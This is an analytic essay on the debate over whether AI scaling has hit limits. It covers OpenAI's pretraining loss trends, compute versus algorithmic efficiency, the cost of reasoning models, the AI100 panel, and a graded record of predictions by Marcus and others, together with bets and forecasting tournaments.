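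The ratio is very sensitive to the earlier slope, because that slope is only 0.022 a year. If it were 0.03, the speed-up would be 5.2 times. The earlier slope also averages a large drop with a long flat stretch. The drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone equals more than three and a half years of decline at the average rate. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

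The cause of the change is disputed. The most dramatic possibility is that AI had begun to speed up research on its own training. Yang (2026), in a Chinese summary for DoNews, reports Pachocki as saying that AI systems were already contributing ideas for pretraining algorithms. But even Pachocki did not describe the change in 2026 as the avalanche of such advances that he expected in 2027 at the earliest.

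*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, in about March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. The date is close to the bend in METR's chart. Meanwhile, the company had been acquiring chips that its pretraining runs had not used. Once it solved the technical problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and enlarge its runs several times in quick succession. Gw guessed that Spud and GPT-6.2 came five or six months apart, which would leave enough time for one of the largest runs, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months. Gw thought this should be the default explanation unless someone offered a better one, but did not insist that it was what happened.

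Alternatively, the chart might be misleading, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a piece of code makes 100 tokens with the old tokenizer and 90 with the new one, and two models, one using each tokenizer, have the same total loss of 91 on it. The model with the old tokenizer has a loss of 0.91 per token and the other about 1.01, although they predict the code equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, GPT-4o and later models were better than the chart suggests, and the stall was milder. The same change could not explain a fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

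The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had a different worry, that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov checked for this effect by measuring loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture for the base models of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Models that did well on one kind of text did well on the others, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. None of these models were OpenAI's, but the finding makes it less likely that the fall in loss is limited to code. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the small size of its test sample affects its figures.

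Anthropic's loss curve helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026. Anthropic tested on different text from OpenAI, so the loss levels can't be compared, but METR compared the shapes of the curves. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic should show a similar one, since it relied on AI at least as heavily for its own research. Its weaker change fits gw's account better, so much of OpenAI's acceleration was probably the end of a delay. That leaves some acceleration at both companies, and AI assistance could explain part of it.

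### Algorithms or computation

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it does not show whether the loss fell because of larger training runs or better training methods. Raschka remarked that he would love to see the loss plotted against training computation.

Kaplan's article gives part of the answer for Anthropic, attributing most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of the number had typically been too high.

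These Claude models used surprisingly little computation, less than five times Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, in early 2023. If the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured for better text and better model recipes multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Over three years, that rate is equivalent to nearly a sevenfold increase in computation, more than the actual increase. Patel and Han's models were tiny, but the result is consistent with Kaplan's view that efficiency gains contributed more than added computation.

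Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. A company could therefore spend far more on computation every year and still train each model with a fairly modest final run. Sutton would have little objection, since people were inventing methods and choosing those that made good use of computation. This is harder to reconcile with the pure scaling claim, because although developers still trained models to predict the next token, much of the improvement came from ideas about how to do it.

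### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the trend for the best models at 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference amounts to about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

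Chain of thought lets a model solve more problems but doesn't make it better at predicting OpenAI's code, and the same is mostly true of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also found this at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised capabilities but hardly changed the loss. Ivanov's result for models with downloadable weights is consistent with this.

Loss and capability scores sometimes moved almost independently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger who had written about Chinchilla compared the companies individually. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, even though its loss was flat. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Some people credited that later change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspected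 that it came from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI had.

METR found no bend in the capability indexes to match the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. On 5 December, three of its researchers tentatively suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens when they reason, a skill that can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. In their account, OpenAI's models had improved in loss and in this skill at different times. If they are right, a company can improve one while the other stalls, and an index that reflects both will look smoother than either.

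Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of capability, one of which improved along a straight line, without the acceleration seen elsewhere in 2024. That measure is based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. This is a small piece of evidence for the narrower reasoning objection, that the new training helps most with the kind of work it rewards.

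Lovely argues that overall progress has been smooth because new ideas take over from old ones. Each idea brings slow gains, then fast ones, and then levels off, but another has usually started by then. Moore's law lasted for decades in the same way, as chip makers replaced each method that reached its limits. This comparison supports the critics more than Lovely's title suggests. Scaling up pretraining with 2023 methods did reach its limits at OpenAI, at least at prices customers would pay. Progress also continues only if there is a new idea to take over. Lovely points out that Moore's law has slowed, from a doubling every two years to one every three.

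### The cost of going on

Ord also argued that progress would slow, for a reason that doesn't depend on OpenAI's chart. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used developers' published graphs to compare training a reasoning model longer by reinforcement learning with letting it write more before it answers. Raising a typical score from 20 to 80 percent took either about 100 times as much computation per answer or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times the training therefore raised scores about as much as letting the model write three times as much.

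Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they were using so little computation for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes a thousandth of the computation used for pretraining, a hundredfold increase adds only about a tenth to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another hundredfold increase multiplies total computation by about 50. A 2025 comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a similar point and said that xAI's Grok 4 had nearly reached that stage. On this view, the rapid gains from reinforcement learning were a one-time effect that moved the longer trend forward by less than a year.

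Longer answers are an alternative, but the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. Ord calculated that the hourly cost of running some models was already close to that of hiring a person. If each new ability needs many more tokens than the last, AI could learn to do a job years before using it for that job is worth the cost.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that this explains the gains so far. One reader's comment on it proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete, which METR's tests measure by the time a skilled person would need. If the longest task grows from one hour to eight and the cost grows from $10 to $80, an hour of work still costs $10, and the comparison with a human wage hasn't changed. Ord's problem arises only if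 the cost grows faster than the task length.

Prices for a given result have also fallen quickly. o3's best result on the first ARC test cost about $4,560 a puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize measured a slightly higher score, 90.5 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro at less than $12 a puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper. GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was close to GPT-4's, so better pretraining explains little of the saving. Ord's argument still holds in a weaker form, since the first system to do something new may be very expensive, as o3 was, but the same results have soon become affordable.

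His argument about reinforcement learning is still stronger than the replies to it. None of them shows that the returns to reinforcement learning are steeper than he estimated, and if they aren't, developers will need better methods or better base models to keep up the pace of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 suggests that it has found better base models.

### The AI100 panel

On 10 November 2026, twelve days before OpenAI published its record, a panel of experts assembled by Stanford University gave the strongest recent statement of the cautious view. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, publishes an assessment every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, which included Norvig, who had defended statistical models against Chomsky. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the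 mainstream*, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but wrote that it was "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considered new high-quality data scarce and computation for the best models too expensive. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

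This describes OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 very well. It fits 2026 less well, because pretraining was improving quickly when the panel published, and larger runs were probably part of the reason.

Kaplan's figure allows a rough test of the panel's two constraints. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations are enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of human text at 300 trillion tokens. With the same computation, a model one-fifth that size, which would be cheaper to run, could be trained on 90 trillion tokens, much closer to the limit. But at the scale Kaplan describes, the amount of text need not have been a constraint, though good text in particular subjects may still be scarce.

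The final training run does not look too expensive either. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice and rents for about $2 an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is well below the billion dollars that Amodei gave as the scale at which leading developers were operating in 2024. Most of that money must go to experiments, failed runs, salaries and the chips used to serve customers.

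The panel's broader complaint that AI "is not yet paying its way" is better supported, since the panel found no clear effect in economic statistics or in companies' returns. Investors could decide that the total cost is too high even while each new model predicts better than the last, and training would then slow for lack of money.

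## 2022 to 2026: how the predictions of both sides have fared

The AI100 panel's warning is too recent to check, but most of the earlier claims are old enough to judge. The table compares them with what happened.

| Claim | Who and when | Test | Outcome | Answered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics can't detect grammar | Chomsky, 1957 | Two nonsense sentences | Passed, 2000 | New method |
| Right answers don't prove understanding | Searle, 1980 | None | Still disputed | Nothing yet |
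| Networks aren't reliably systematic | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | New uses of "jump" | Nearly perfect, 2023 | New method |
| Pronoun puzzles need common sense | Levesque, 2011 | Winograd schemas | GPT-3 scored 88% | Mostly scale |
| Word prediction won't teach agreement | Linzen and colleagues, 2016 | Distant verbs | Mostly right, 2018 | Better tuning |
| Text can't teach meaning | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Bear attack | Usable advice | Scale and new training; meaning disputed |
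| Scaling one design is enough | Branwen, 2020 | Reasoning tests | Big gains only from 2024 | New method |
| 40% on MATH takes 10^35 parameters | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | MATH | 62 billion sufficed, 2022 | New method, helped by scale |
| Scaling won't bring reliable reasoning | Marcus, 2022 | None given | Much better, still uneven | New method, in part |
| Models can't plan | Kambhampati's group, 2022 | Disguised blocks | o1 solved 53% | New method |
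| Long answers go wrong | LeCun, 2023 | Long proofs | Correct, 2026 | New method |
| Human text runs out by 2032 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Training-set sizes | Limit not publicly reached | Open; reuse and synthetic text help |
| Pretraining has stalled | News reports, 2024 | OpenAI's loss | Flat, then fell in 2026 | Both, in unknown shares |

Few of these claims came with a date, and some had no test until someone else proposed one. It is hard to tell whether such predictions were wrong or just vague. Some people did commit to numbers in advance.

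### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, including AI, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Both groups also expected lower scores than AI achieved on MATH, on the MMLU exam questions and on a reading test called QuALITY, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

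One surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, since an event with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises are stronger evidence, because if the questions had been independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But faster progress in AI could cause all four outcomes, so the errors look more like one big mistake than four separate ones.

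The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends, or one that predicted no change. The no-change algorithm was hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that never happened.

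Forecasts for 2025 were better. As a group, forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI found one large miss, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. AI progress in 2026 was then faster than expected. The blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions in mid-January, and by early March the one about long software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks at 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most.

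### A fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine objects correctly within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same problem for sentences, where a system has to keep track of who loves whom. Vitor thought a real solution would be about as hard as building general intelligence.

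Scott Alexander's bet on image models covered five prompts, with ten images for each. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Within months he announced victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and professional raters at the data company Surge AI accepted only one of the five prompts. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90 percent chance that the raters would declare a win for 2023, but the best generator passed on only two prompts. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o passed on all five, and Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge, ruled for Alexander. Alexander published the pictures in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

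Vitor had come to think the bet's terms were too generous because they counted only the best image, as he wrote in a comment on Marcus's newsletter. The terms were generous, since a generator that drew each scene correctly one time in five would win 99 percent of the time if its attempts were independent. But GPT-4o's winning pictures were all first attempts, so the extra attempts made no difference to the result.

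Marcus raised a more serious objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained for them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Memorized prompts can't explain all of GPT-4o's improvement, though, because it also drew for Marcus a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

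Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o failed on, involving a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven holding a key. He compared its failure to that of a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. Both men's examples show that the models had improved a lot but still had limits. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

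The bet is weak evidence about pure scaling. Alexander guessed in 2022 that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, but OpenAI also changed the method. DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator, while GPT-4o produces images with the language model itself.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus gave no date or score in his 2022 essay, but within three months he had offered Elon Musk a bet on specific tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022, in Fortune). On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on a similar list of ten tasks that left out the cooking. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027,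 and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't.

At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17 percent. Some of the tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. But three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses unless AI does at least one of these three, even if it does everything else on the list.

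In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. The Riemann proof in November would presumably count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but Alpöge guided the search, so it probably fails the condition about human involvement. The proof is also relevant to the task of converting published proofs into computer-checkable form. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. That is an impressive use of Lean, but to pass this task, an AI must convert every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

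### Optimistic forecasts that failed

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions about AI and marked four as missed. The misses were Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The only correct prediction was of Olympiad gold. The site picks the loudest predictions, so this score doesn't show how often optimists are right in general. Marcus publicly rejected Musk's forecast when Musk made it. According to Marcus in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet against it to $10 million.

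Hinton concluded too quickly that a program that reads scans well could replace radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, so such a program does only part of their job.

Self-driving cars have a longer record of missed dates. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla only started a small service in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car. By then Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already running taxis without drivers in several American cities, so the problem was not insurmountable. But a car has to handle rare events safely, and Marcus was right to emphasise how much harder that is than doing well on average.

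Amodei's forecast was more wrong about timing than direction. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience describes writing code by hand for the last time in late 2025. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he reviewed, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 would have predicted well. A similar correction works for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

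### Marcus's case that he was right

Marcus thinks many people misremember his essay. In a 2026 post on X, he wrote that it argued that pure scaling of language models would not produce general intelligence and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. He considers both points proved, and wrote that the essay was not about AI's upper limits. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), he argued that if OpenAI needed a new technique to build o1, scaling the old one had not been enough.

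The record supports him on that point. His evidence for the second point is more mixed. He noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a checker that applies fixed rules, and counted this as a success for neurosymbolic AI, his name for hybrids of neural networks and symbols. But the checker takes no part in R1's reasoning once training ends. If using a fixed rule in training made a model a hybrid, GPT-3 would be one too, because its training program used a fixed rule to compare each prediction with the actual next token.

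R1 does write out its steps in symbols, which is closer to what Marcus had in mind. But in his essay, Marcus valued symbols because they let a program apply a rule correctly to any number. A reasoning model learns its rules and sometimes breaks them, as it did on the Tower of Hanoi with around eight discs, which a short symbolic program solves every time. Even if the model counts as symbolic, it still lacks the reliability that symbols were supposed to bring.

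Marcus has a better case when a model uses tools, since Lean and a Python interpreter are symbolic programs in exactly his sense. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a conventional program of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, and he concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". Although the surrounding program surely helped, the timing suggests that a better network made the difference. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, but *November Inflection* dates the big improvement to November 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, to run in it.

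Some successes in reasoning did not need a symbolic tool. The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that reached Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal checker. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests hybrids more directly. Its purely symbolic program solved 13 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.5 percent in the contest, better than either alone. The symbolic part therefore helped, but much less than other improvements did, since the best entry that year scored 91.25 percent.

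Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about the state of each level while playing the games of ARC-AGI-3. The notes resemble the explicit models of the world he had wanted. But if Astra learned to write them in training, they are also evidence that a network can acquire such models without engineers building them in. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra to show whether it learned them that way, as Marcus complained.

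Marcus's modest restatement also leaves out some of what he said. The essay's title was about deep learning, not pure scaling, and three months after it appeared Minerva made large gains in mathematics with no symbolic component. In 2025 he still told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that generative AI does not work for everyday formal reasoning about the world, or for the kind that chess requires. That claim is about the technology itself, and 2026 results in mathematics make it very hard to defend. When he defended his record in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader replied that current models handle all the examples he had once used to show that GPT-2 could not reason. He has conceded that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing researched reports, might work.

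Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* (2025), he wrote that reliability had been the key issue all along. In October 2026, a day after OpenAI released its 722 papers, he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are easy to check. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company had said so little about its method.

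### Will the next wall fall too?

Amodei admitted in 2024 that he based his prediction of further progress only on past progress. Predictions made that way have done well since. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. One of two people who had bet on slower progress conceded in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he would probably lose. He hadn't noticed that extending past trends would reach the milestones in his bet.

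Trend lines had long suggested that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). It hasn't clearly done so yet, but in summer 2026 a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, down from 20 a year earlier. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

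A simple calculation shows how far this kind of reasoning goes. Suppose, generously, that all four objections on Amodei's list have fallen. If the chance of success is the same each time but otherwise unknown, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next k objections will also fall, after n have done so, as

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

If four out of four objections have failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one an 83 percent chance of failing, but only a 50 percent chance that the next five all fail. The perfect record is therefore a good reason to expect the next objection to fail, but not to conclude that scaling will never hit a wall.

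The record is also imperfect because people remember failed predictions of a wall better than correct ones, which tend to be forgotten once everyone accepts them. Tables of word sequences did hit a wall, and no practical enlargement of PaLM would have reached 40 percent on MATH, but researchers changed methods and the field kept advancing. Critics are selective too, and cite the failed prediction about radiologists more often than AI's results at the Olympiad. Forecasting tournaments largely avoid this problem because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

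Both sides also change their tests. After models passed the Winograd schema test, its designers decided that passing did not require common sense. Marcus answers each solved prompt with a new one. Supporters of scaling once used the word to mean bigger models and more text, but it now often includes reinforcement learning and longer answers, so almost any progress can count as a success for scaling. Greg Brockman has claimed that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, although Marcus knows of no AI that has passed any of his ten tasks. Replacing a flawed test is sensible, but it can't settle an earlier dispute. Marcus's prediction about image generators would be easy to judge if the two sides agreed now on who will write the prompts, how many to use, and how well people must do on them.

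Lovely compares AI's progress to Moore's law, which suggests that the trend might continue even after current methods reach their limits. When chip makers could get no further with one wavelength of light for printing circuits, they moved to another. People who predicted the end of Moore's law were often right about the method they were looking at. But Lovely also says that AI's progress can't continue forever, and even a slowdown matters. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold improvement, while doubling every three years gives only a tenfold one.

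Rising costs are the most obvious thing that could break the pattern. In 2024 Amodei described spending that would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in three years. Another three years at that rate would take it to $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues more generally that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. AI could make up for this by doing more of the research itself, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. METR, in an assessment Williams also cites, judges that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration.

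Progress could also slow if reasoning training levels off before anyone finds a method to replace it, or if the remaining problems differ from the ones already solved. The second possibility is the bigger worry for anyone extrapolating from past progress, because models overcame the objections about reasoning fastest on tasks where a program could check the answer. Success on those tasks is weaker evidence that models will be able to judge a research proposal or write a great novel. A slowdown should show up first in measurements like METR's. If the doubling time for the length of software tasks that models can complete returned from three or four months to seven or more, and stayed there for a year while spending kept rising, the critics would have better evidence than they had in 2022 or 2024.
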